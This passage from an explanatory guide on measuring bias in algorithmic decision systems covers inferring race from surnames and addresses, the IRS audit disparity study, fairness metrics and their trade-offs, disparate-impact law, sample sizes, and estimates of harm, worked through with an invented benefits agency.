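| Infer membership | Population tables, such as race by surname and by district | Wrong labels may be related to the decisions under study |

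Asking people which group they belong to is usually the most accurate method for those who answer. American lenders can do this in a limited way, by inviting applicants to state their race on the understanding that the answer will be used only to check compliance. Linking to existing records avoids new questions. For example, a benefits agency may find that another department already records disability. Inferring group membership from names and addresses requires no contact with anyone, but it works only for characteristics that correlate with them, so it is of little use for disability.

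### Surname and address as a calculation

The best-known method of inference is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address into a probability for each race. For race r, surname s and place g, the formula is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all the races. The first term is the share of people with that surname who are of race r. The second is the share of people of race r who live in that place, which is proportional to the place's share of race r divided by the national share.

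The example below uses an invented surname and a real census tract in Autauga County, Alabama. The tract's figures come from *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018). The national shares are approximate.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with this surname | 45% | 50% | 3% | 2% |
| Adults in the tract | 86% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
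| Adults in the country | 67% | 12% | 14% | 5% |
| Surname share × tract share ÷ national share | 0.578 | 0.417 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Probability | 57.6% | 41.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The surname alone makes this person slightly more likely to be Black than white, and the address reverses that.

The calculation assumes that surname and place are independent within each race, which is often false. For example, Americans with Vietnamese and Korean surnames fall into the same census category but tend to live in different places. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a correction by Greengard and Gelman, who take the joint frequencies of surnames and places from state voter files. The method also needs official tables of race by surname, which many countries do not publish.

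The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, used BISG to support a case against Ally Bank over car loans, which ended in a $98 million settlement. The CFPB's *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014) cites research finding that the method is more accurate than surname or address alone. Critics said it exaggerated disparities, and a congressional committee published a report with "junk science" in its title. The two sides were partly addressing different questions, because a method can predict race fairly well and still mismeasure the gap between races.

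### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

Suppose the invented city's records of errors are accurate, so that the system flags 10 percent of group B's error-free applications and 5 percent of group A's. The city does not record group membership and has to infer it. Among error-free applications, 80 percent of those it labels B really come from B, and so do 5 percent of those it labels A. If mislabelling is unrelated to being flagged within each true group, the city will measure these false positive rates:

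- Labelled B: 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 5 = 9 percent
- Labelled A: 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 10 = 5.25 percent

The measured gap is 3.75 points instead of the true 5, because each labelled group is a mixture. The measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by 0.80 − 0.05, or 0.75, so an analyst who knew those two shares could divide by 0.75 to recover the true gap. To estimate the shares, the city would need the true group membership of at least a sample of applicants.

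The correction fails if mislabelling is related to being flagged. Suppose the city infers group from neighbourhood, and the system also flags by neighbourhood, treating all residents of a neighbourhood alike. To produce true rates of 10 and 5 percent with the same share of wrong labels, the system would have to flag about 11.6 percent of error-free applications in the neighbourhoods labelled B and 4.7 percent elsewhere. The city would measure those rates too, so it would find a gap of nearly 7 points when the true gap is 5. Dividing by 0.75 would increase the error.

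Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example. A rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70 and 30 percent, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who assigns all residents to their neighbourhood's majority group measures rates of 100 and 0 percent, a gap of 100 points. In their second example, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood but still approves more people in the rich one, and the analyst measures a gap of 46 points when the true gap is 10.

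Chen and colleagues propose keeping the probabilities instead of turning them into labels. A person with a 42 percent chance of being Black counts as 0.42 of a Black applicant and 0.58 of a white one. In their first example, this recovers the true gap of 40 points. In the second, it gives about 18 points, which is too high but much closer to the true gap than 46. The weighted method is wrong only to the extent that outcomes differ by group among people with the same surname and address, or whatever else the analyst used.

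Researchers tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. The public data omit surnames, so the researchers inferred race from census tract alone. Assigning each applicant to a single race overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each race understated the gaps, because in most places lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

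The labelling results also depended heavily on the probability the analyst required before assigning a label. Raising this threshold from 50 to 90 percent increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5 to 63 percent and tended to increase the overstatement. An analyst without the true labels cannot tell which threshold is best.

Unlike the mortgage researchers, a developer testing a system before launch can infer group membership from information that includes every input to the system. Two people with identical information must then get the same decision, so the weighted estimate of selection rates is correct as long as the group membership probabilities are correct. This argument doesn't apply to false positive rates, because people with identical inputs may still differ in whether their applications contain errors.

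### Reporting a range

Without such an assumption, the two data sets seldom determine a single answer. Suppose one district sends the city 100 applications, 30 of them from group B, and the system flags 20. Anywhere from 0 to 20 of the flagged applications could be from B, so B's selection rate is between 0 and 67 percent. If 95 of the 100 applications came from B, at least 15 of the flagged ones would have to be from B, and the range would narrow to between 16 and 21 percent.

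Kallus and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method. If a share p of the people in a cell (everyone with the same surname and address, say) belong to a group, and the system selects a share q of the cell, the share who are both in the group and selected lies between

max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

Adding the lower limits across all cells gives the lowest selection rate for the group that the data allow, and adding the upper limits gives the highest. For two groups, the smallest possible gap is the first group's lowest rate minus the second group's highest, and the largest possible gap is the first group's highest rate minus the second group's lowest. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, which an analyst should report separately because a larger sample reduces only that part.

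The ranges can be very wide. In a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, with county and income as the proxies for race, every range contained both the true gap in approval rates and zero, so an auditor could not have said which group lenders favoured. The second case was an algorithm that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, tested on records of 4,891 patients. Certain genetic variants predict both race and the right dose, and with these as proxies the range excluded zero. Among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend it to Asian patients than to others.

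An analyst can narrow a range by adding assumptions, but then has to defend them. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, for example, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues use surnames as an instrumental variable. Roughly, they assume that a surname is related to the outcome only through race, once other recorded facts are taken into account. On North Carolina voter records, their method cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84 percent.

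### Racial disparity in American tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, does not record taxpayers' race or use it to select returns for audit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues analysed about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and census area, which typically contains 600 to 3,000 people.

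The method of Kallus and colleagues gave ranges too wide to show even the direction of the disparity. So Elzayn and colleagues calculated two estimates that err in known ways. The first weights each taxpayer by the probability of being Black, as Chen and colleagues suggest. The second is the slope of a regression of audits on that probability. In large samples,

weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

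regression estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b),

where D is the true difference in audit rates, Y is whether the IRS audited the return, B is whether the taxpayer is Black, and b is the estimated probability. If both covariances are positive, the first estimate is too low and the second too high, so the truth lies between them. The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, it more often audits those whose names and addresses suggest that they are Black.

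To check this, Treasury economists matched tax records by name and address to North Carolina voter records, which contain self-reported race. They worked in a separate, protected environment and gave the other researchers only anonymised results. About 47 percent of the records had a unique match, which linked some 2.5 million taxpayers. Both covariances were positive, and smaller matched samples from six other states gave similar results.

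The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points when the overall rate was about half a percent. Most of the disparity arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low- and middle-income workers. Even within that group, the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. The range holds only if the North Carolina check applies nationally, but the lower estimate of the difference is far enough above zero that a modest failure of this assumption would not change the conclusion.

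The IRS's choice of target explains much of the disparity. Its main programme for selecting these claimants for audit targeted wrongly claimed credits. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate a system that instead targeted the largest total of unpaid tax, and it selected Black claimants less often than others. Nobody could have detected the effect of this choice without some estimate of race.

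After an early version of the study appeared in January 2023, congressional leaders called for closer scrutiny of race in tax enforcement (Kamath, Ng and Shanthikumar, 2024). Later that year the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own initial research supported the finding, and that it would substantially reduce postal audits of people claiming the credit. Fewer audits would narrow the gap in percentage points, but the ratio between the groups' audit rates could stay the same unless the IRS also changed how it chose whom to audit.

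### The European rule and the privacy objection

The EU's AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems, broadly their developers, to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that score people for credit or public benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The permission covers data such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. It doesn't cover sex or age, but an agency can normally test for bias by sex or age without it.

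The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
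- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias. Article 4a permits everyone else to test for bias but does not require it. The ban on access by other parties could obstruct an outside audit, or a link between agencies like the American one, depending on how regulators interpret the ban. Inferring ethnicity from surnames probably does not avoid the rule, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that information which indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic counts as sensitive data.

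European data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for the permission to stay narrow and apply only where strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. The Dutch tax authority's fraud database gives grounds for their caution. It contained entries on "non-western appearance", which were not collected to protect the people concerned. Records of ethnicity or religion can also leak, and a later government can use them for another purpose.

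However, leaving the characteristic unrecorded did not protect Black taxpayers in the United States, and it made the disparity harder to prove. The privacy objection is strongest against a permanent, named record that caseworkers can open, which a test before launch doesn't need. With 500 error-free applicants known to be from group A and 500 from group B, the invented city could measure the 5-point gap to within about 3 points. It could ask a sample of last year's applicants which group they belong to, keep the answers with a separate team and delete them after the test. The main weakness would be that some people wouldn't answer, especially if those who had been needlessly investigated were less willing to.

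A sample like that cannot settle the question for very small groups. If only 40 applicants belong to a particular religion, the estimate will be too uncertain to use, and publishing it may reveal who they are. The city would learn more about groups this small by reading individual cases and talking to the people involved.

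## Choosing error and disparity metrics and setting limits

Even with sound labels and a reliable record of who belongs to which group, an analyst has to decide which numbers to compare. The same results can support opposite conclusions. If the invented city's records are accurate, its system produces these figures:

| Metric | Question | Group A | Group B | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | What share of all applications does the system flag? | 840 / 8,000 = 10.5% | 400 / 2,000 = 20% | B |
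| False positive rate | What share of error-free applications does it flag? | 360 / 7,200 = 5% | 160 / 1,600 = 10% | B |
| False discovery rate | What share of flags are wrong? | 360 / 840 = 42.9% | 160 / 400 = 40% | A |
| Wrongly flagged share | What share of all applications does it flag wrongly? | 360 / 8,000 = 4.5% | 160 / 2,000 = 8% | B |
| False negative rate | What share of applications with errors does it miss? | 320 / 800 = 40% | 160 / 400 = 40% | Neither |

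A city official could truthfully say that flags are slightly more reliable for group B than for group A. An advocate could reply, also truthfully, that an applicant from group B who has made no mistake is twice as likely to face an investigation as one from group A. The official divides B's 160 wrong flags by all of B's flags, while the advocate divides them by all of B's error-free applications.

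The right metric depends partly on what happens after a person is flagged. When a flag leads to an investigation, the people harmed most are those flagged without cause, so the false positive rate is a natural choice. When it leads to extra medical care, the harm falls on the patients the system misses, so the false negative rate matters more. Equal selection rates suit hiring or university admissions, where law or policy may call for them, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found them hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that doctors have no reason to want equal rates of diagnosis for men and women if a disease is more common in one sex. Amsterdam had to make this kind of choice for the welfare model it piloted in 2023.

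### Calibration

The metrics above use only the flags, while calibration concerns the scores behind them. The hospital software was roughly calibrated for spending but not for illness. Suppose the city's system gives each application one of four scores and flags those that score 0.4 or more.

| Score | Group A: applications | Group A: with an error | Group B: applications | Group B: with an error |
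|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 360 | 288 | 200 | 160 |
| 0.4 | 480 | 192 | 200 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 1,600 | 320 | 800 | 160 |
| 0 | 5,560 | 0 | 800 | 0 |

A calibrated score can still produce flags that are more accurate for one group than for another. The score here is perfectly calibrated, so in both groups 80 percent of applications that score 0.8 contain an error, 40 percent of those that score 0.4 do, and so on. But 57 percent of flagged applications in A contain an error, compared with 60 percent in B, because a larger share of B's flagged applications have the top score.

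A score can also be calibrated for one characteristic and not for another. COMPAS, an American score for predicting reoffending, is roughly calibrated by race. But Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) report in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that in Broward County, Florida, about 55 percent of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65 percent of men with the same score. A judge who treats women and men with that score alike therefore holds women to a stricter standard.

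Passing the calibration test is weak evidence of fairness, because a lender can pass it while discriminating. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) describe a bank that scores applicants only by postcode and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each area default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with high default rates.

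### Why equally reliable flags can produce unequal error rates

The official and the advocate were arguing over a conflict that follows from arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, N its size, FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of its flags that are right. The number of wrong flags is FPR × (1 − p) × N, and the number of right flags is (1 − FNR) × p × N. The ratio of wrong flags to right ones is also (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives an identity that Chouldechova published:

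FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

For the invented city, it gives:

- Group A: 0.10 / 0.90 × 0.429 / 0.571 × 0.60 = 0.05
- Group B: 0.20 / 0.80 × 0.40 / 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.10

The first factor is 2.25 times as large for B as for A. The middle one is slightly smaller for B because its flags are a little more reliable, and the last is the same for both. So the difference in base rates more than accounts for B's doubled false positive rate. This explanation depends on the base rates being accurate, and faulty labels can distort them.

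In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that the COMPAS risk score rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company that developed the score, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. To resolve this dispute, Chouldechova analysed records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and found that both statements were true. The recorded reoffending rate was 51 percent among the Black defendants and 39 percent among the white defendants. If high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups and false negative rates were equal, this difference alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants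 who reoffended.

Her general result follows from the identity. If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. (The exception is a system whose flags are never wrong, which has a false positive rate of zero in every group.)

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores, with no threshold involved. They considered three conditions:

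- **Calibration within groups:** among the members of each group with a given score, the expected share of true cases equals the score.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people for whom the predicted outcome is false have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people for whom it is true have the same average score in both groups.

Scores can meet all three conditions only if the available information predicts every outcome perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. Under a second theorem, scores can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The invented city's scores meet the first condition and fail the other two. Error-free applications have an average score of 0.06 in group A and 0.13 in group B, while applications with errors have average scores of 0.46 and 0.48. The theorems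 also apply to scores that a human official assigns.

The theorems rule out perfect equality on all the metrics at once, but better data can still reduce errors for every group. Neither paper claims that a gain on one metric always requires a loss on another, though people sometimes read the results that way. If the city's system made half as many mistakes of each kind in each group, its false positive rate would fall to 2.5 percent in A and 5 percent in B, and its false negative rate would fall to 20 percent in both. Its flags would be right 78 percent of the time in A and 80 percent in B. The gaps in false positive rates and in PPV would both shrink.

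### The case against equal error rates

When metrics conflict, someone has to decide which to prioritise. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue against requiring equality in any metric computed from a confusion matrix, including selection rates and false positive rates. Their main example is diabetes screening in the United States, where they suppose that a blood test is worthwhile for anyone with at least a 1.5 percent risk. If doctors apply that threshold to everyone, they will test 79 percent of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67 percent of white Americans without it. These false positive rates differ because a larger share of Asian Americans have a risk above the threshold. To equalise the rates, doctors would have to turn away some Asian Americans who should be tested, or test white Americans whose risk is too low to justify it.

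The underlying problem is inframarginality. Whether two groups face the same standard depends on how the decision-maker treats people close to the threshold, but an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that if the best threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1, then for almost every combination of group risk distributions, no policy that maximises utility will equalise selection rates or false positive rates.

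The best threshold depends on costs. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's account of bail, a judge should detain a defendant if the risk of a crime is at least the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing the crime. By the same reasoning, the invented city is right to flag scores of 0.4 and ignore scores of 0.2 if finding an error is worth 2.5 to 5 times the cost of an investigation.

A false positive rate can also fall without anyone being treated better. Suppose the city made each error-free applicant in group B file a second form every year, and the system never flagged these extra forms. The number of error-free applications from B would double to 3,200, and the false positive rate would fall from 10 to 5 percent. The city would still investigate the same 160 people, and every error-free applicant in B would have more paperwork. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a similar example in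 which prosecutors start charging more Black people with minor drug offences. If courts release these low-risk defendants before trial, the false positive rate for Black defendants falls.

### The reply

The diabetes example suits the critics' argument because patients benefit from a well-chosen threshold. When a city investigates applicants for benefit errors, the applicants gain little or nothing from a well-chosen threshold, and most of the gain goes to the city. Chouldechova shows that if everyone flagged receives the same extra penalty, the difference between the average penalties of innocent people in the two groups equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by that extra penalty. The gap therefore measures a real burden on people who did nothing wrong, even if differing base rates fully explain it.

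Corbett-Davies and colleagues also consider decisions whose goals people disagree about. In university admissions, for example, they show that enforcing various formal fairness criteria typically produces a student body that is both less diverse and less academically prepared than some alternative. But some people may regard an equal burden of mistakes as a goal in its own right. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) treat fairness as a second objective alongside the decision-maker's own. They find that the decision rules on the "Pareto frontier", where improving one objective means giving up some of the other, apply a separate threshold to each group.

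The invented city can compare three ways of choosing 1,240 applications to investigate. The first is a lottery. The second is the present system, which uses one threshold for everybody. The third equalises the false positive rates by moving about 103 investigations from group B applications that score 0.4 to group A applications that score 0.2.

| | Lottery | One threshold | Equal false positive rates |
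|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, A and B | 12.4%, 12.4% | 5%, 10% | 6.1%, 6.1% |
| False negative rate, A and B | 87.6%, 87.6% | 40%, 40% | 37%, 50% |
| Share of flags that are right, A and B | 10%, 20% | 57%, 60% | 53%, 67% |
| Errors found | 149 | 720 | 699 |

The critics are right that equality alone is a poor target. The lottery has equal false positive and false negative rates, yet error-free applicants in both groups are better off under the present system. The option in the third column is harder to dismiss. The city would find 21 fewer errors a year (about 3 percent), while the false positive rate would fall by nearly four points in group B and rise by about one point in group A. Group B would also have about 41 more undetected errors, some of them overpayments that the city will later want back.

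Wilms and Heitz include a principle from the philosopher John Rawls that judges a policy by how the worst-off group fares. It separates these options better than a limit on the gap does. The worst-off group's false positive rate is 12.4 percent under the lottery, 10 percent with one threshold and 6.1 percent in the third column. A limit on this rate has to come with a fixed number of investigations, or the city could meet it by investigating nobody.

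Separate thresholds can treat people with the same score differently. The present system flags everyone who scores 0.4, but the third option flags everyone in group A with that score and only about half of the group B applicants who have it. People in group A could fairly call that unequal treatment, and it may be illegal. American employment law has expressly banned different cut-off scores by race or sex since 1991. Wilms and Heitz also find that, for some fairness metrics, a rule on the frontier may favour people who are less likely to succeed over others in the same group who are more likely to. Their frontier may be more useful as a benchmark than as a design, because it shows how far an existing system falls short of the best possible combination, and so whether a search for a less discriminatory alternative could succeed.

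### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical limit comes from American employment law. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, enforcers generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 30 percent of white applicants and 21 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the 0.8 limit. This is a screening test and doesn't determine whether the employer broke the law. Enforcers may act on a smaller difference if it is statistically and practically significant, or discount a larger one based on few cases. Auditors of hiring software in New York City calculate a similar ratio.

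People sometimes apply the four-fifths rule to decisions outside employment, where it can give strange results. The rule compares rates of a favourable outcome, which in the invented city means not being flagged. Those rates are 89.5 percent for group A and 80 percent for group B, so the ratio is 0.89 and the system passes, although it flags group B 1.9 times as often as group A. Comparing flag rates instead would give a ratio of 10.5 / 20, or 0.53, far below four-fifths.

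The four-fifths rule is a weak test when the bad outcome is uncommon. A system that flags no more than 20 percent of any group always passes. Even if the city flagged 20 percent of group B and nobody in group A, the ratio of the shares not flagged would be 80 / 100, which meets the four-fifths threshold. The rule also does not test whether the flags are correct. An analyst who uses a ratio for a rare penalty should compare the rates of the penalty and also report the difference in percentage points, because a ratio of two is a gap of 0.1 points when the lower rate is 0.1 percent and 10 points when it is 10 percent.

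### The American retreat from disparate impact

The four-fifths rule is a tool for enforcing disparate-impact law, which prohibits practices that harm a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high-school diploma for promotion, which shut out many Black workers and had little to do with job performance. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. Once a plaintiff shows that a practice causes a disparity, the employer must prove that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

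The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. In 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end such liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then dropped the theory from their civil rights work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretations of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, are unconstitutional. The federal personnel office removed the Guidelines from its own hiring rules effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines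 References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. In August the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they in effect force companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review by October.

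None of this repeals the statute, and the Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue. Former leaders of federal equal-employment agencies replied that the Supreme Court has for years applied both the law's ban on intentional discrimination and its ban on disparate impact. They also objected that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. In September 2026 the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states issued *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which says that disparate-impact liability is constitutional and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws that Congress passed. It recommends that organisations collect data to check whether their practices are fair.

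An American employer therefore still has a legal reason to compare groups before it launches a hiring tool, but will have less official guidance on how to do it. The National Law Review advises employers to keep analysing their data, and to do so through lawyers so that the results are privileged. If many employers follow that advice, outsiders may see fewer results even if employers test just as much.

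### European law and the missing metric

European Union law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. A neutral practice is unlawful if it would put people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Grazioso and colleagues emphasise the word "would". The disadvantage does not need to have happened yet, so a test before launch can supply relevant evidence. A statistical disparity can shift the burden of proof to the organisation, but it does not prove discrimination.

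From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits to look for bias. The Act does not specify a metric or a limit, so the choice is left to providers, technical standards and ultimately the courts' reading of discrimination law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on managing bias in AI systems, prEN 18283. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers.

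Until then, a provider has to choose a metric and defend the choice, which is easier if it records the metric, the limit and the reasons before seeing any results. Otherwise, the invented city could report only the false discovery rate, out of five possible metrics, and claim that its system slightly favours group B.

### How many cases a test needs

All the figures so far come from 10,000 applications with known answers. A test before launch may cover only a few hundred, because staff have to examine each one. Suppose the city draws 500 at random. About 100 will come from group B, and about 80 of those will be error-free. If the system flags 8 of the 80, the measured false positive rate is 10 percent. This matches the true rate, but the city has no way of knowing that.

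A confidence interval shows how far off the estimate could plausibly be. The Wilson interval works well for small samples and low rates. For a measured rate r among n cases, its limits are

[r + z²/2n ± z √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With r = 0.10 and n = 80, the interval runs from about 5 to 19 percent. Group A would have about 360 error-free applications, and a measured rate of 5 percent would have an interval of about 3 to 8 percent. The two intervals overlap, and the data are consistent with anything from no gap to a very large one.

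Before collecting any data, the city can calculate the test's power, which is the chance that it will produce a statistically significant result if the gap really is 5 points. With 500 applications, the power is about 30 percent. Reaching 80 percent, a common target, takes about 2,000 applications. Most of these would come from group A, where the city already has more cases than it needs. If the city knows each applicant's group, it can sample about 480 applications from A and 540 from B and reach the same power with about half as many applications.

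These calculations should affect how the city words its limit. If a system fails only when the difference between the groups is statistically significant, systems will rarely fail a small test, so developers have a reason to test as few cases as possible. It is safer to make the developer show that the gap is small. The city might, for example, allow a gap of up to 7 points and require the whole 95 percent interval to lie below that. For a measured gap of 5 points, the interval runs from about −2 to 12 points with 500 applications and from 1.5 to 8.5 with 2,000, so the system would fail both times. With all 10,000 applications, the interval narrows to between 3.4 and 6.6, and the system would pass. Under this rule, uncertainty counts against the developer, who therefore has a reason to collect more data. A larger sample does not correct wrong labels, however.

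### Intersecting groups

A system can treat two groups equally on average and still treat some of their members very differently. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and each is half men and half women. A system flags 20 percent of the women in A, 20 percent of the men in B, and nobody else. The flag rate is then 10 percent for A, for B, for men, and for women, so an analyst who compares A with B, and then men with women, will find no difference. Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to produce a chosen result.

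Testing every combination of characteristics is difficult because the number of cases in each one falls quickly. If half of group B are women and a tenth of those women are disabled, a test of 500 applications will include about five disabled women from group B, of whom perhaps four made no error. If the system flags none of the four, the Wilson interval for their false positive rate runs from 0 to 49 percent. Even the full year's 10,000 applications would include only about 80 error-free ones from disabled women in group B, so the city's estimate for them would be no more precise than its estimate for group B as a whole from a test of 500.

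Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. Five ethnic groups, two sexes, four age bands and two disability statuses make 80 combinations. Even if the system treated them all identically, separate tests at the usual 5 percent level would produce about four significant differences on average. Applying a stricter level to each test prevents most of these but makes real differences harder to detect in groups that already have too few cases.

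Kearns and colleagues handle small subgroups by weighting each subgroup's disparity by its size, as Grazioso and colleagues explain. This stops a few unusual cases from dominating the result. But a severe disparity in a very small group then counts for little, which is hard to accept if the test is meant to protect people from harms that averages hide.

When a decision has more than two outcomes, comparing each outcome separately leaves even fewer cases per comparison. But Grazioso and colleagues warn that reducing such decisions to yes or no can hide differences among the merged outcomes. The invented city, for example, might respond to a flag with a letter, an interview or a home visit. Equal flag rates would then look fair even if applicants in group A mostly got letters and those in group B mostly got visits.

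The city can make some progress by choosing a few combinations in advance, guided by past complaints or by what is known about similar systems. It can then draw extra cases from those groups, or combine several years of records if the rules and the population have not changed much. It can also use a multilevel model, which estimates a small group's rate partly from its own cases and partly from the pattern in related groups. This gives steadier estimates, but it pulls each group's rate towards the others, so it can understate the harm to a group that the system treats unusually badly.

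## Turning error rates into estimates of harm

The invented city's system flags 5 percent of error-free applications in group A and 10 percent in group B. Those rates describe how often the system makes a mistake. To estimate harm, an analyst also needs to know what the mistake does to people and how bad that is. For each possible consequence c, the analyst multiplies three quantities, and then adds up the results:

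expected harm = Σ N × P(c) × S(c),

where N is the number of people affected, P(c) is the probability that the decision causes the consequence, and S(c) is its severity. The analyst then subtracts the same sum for a stated alternative, such as the city's current practice.

Suppose needless investigations delay benefit payments, and as a result one in ten of the households investigated in group A miss the rent, compared with three in ten in group B, where fewer households have savings.

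| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 360 | 160 |
| Probability that the investigation causes missed rent | 10% | 30% |
| Households that miss rent | 36 | 48 |
| Share of all applicants | 0.45% | 2.4% |

Group A has more than twice as many wrong flags as group B but fewer missed payments. The risk of missing rent because of a wrong flag differs between the groups by a factor of more than five, compared with a factor of two for the false positive rate.

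The probabilities must leave out rent that people would have missed anyway. If 36 percent of wrongly investigated households in group B missed the rent, and so did 6 percent of similar households that nobody investigated, the investigation accounts for 30 percentage points. The probabilities also depend on what staff do with the output, because a system that staff ignore does little harm or good, whatever its error rates. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored software that recommended employment programmes.

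### Comparing the system with caseworkers

Suppose caseworkers currently choose which applications to investigate. They find as many errors in each group as the system would, but they wrongly investigate 580 people in group A and 120 in group B.

| | Caseworkers | System | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong investigations, A | 580 | 360 | −220 |
| Wrong investigations, B | 120 | 160 | +40 |
| Wrong investigations, total | 700 | 520 | −180 |
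| Missed rent, A | 58 | 36 | −22 |
| Missed rent, B | 36 | 48 | +12 |
| Missed rent, total | 94 | 84 | −10 |

The system cuts wrong investigations by 26 percent and missed rent by 11 percent overall, but both rise by a third in group B, which was already worse off. Using the second total to measure harm also means treating a missed payment as equally bad for everyone. If a missed payment did more than about 1.8 times as much damage in group B, perhaps because landlords there evict sooner, the system would increase total harm.

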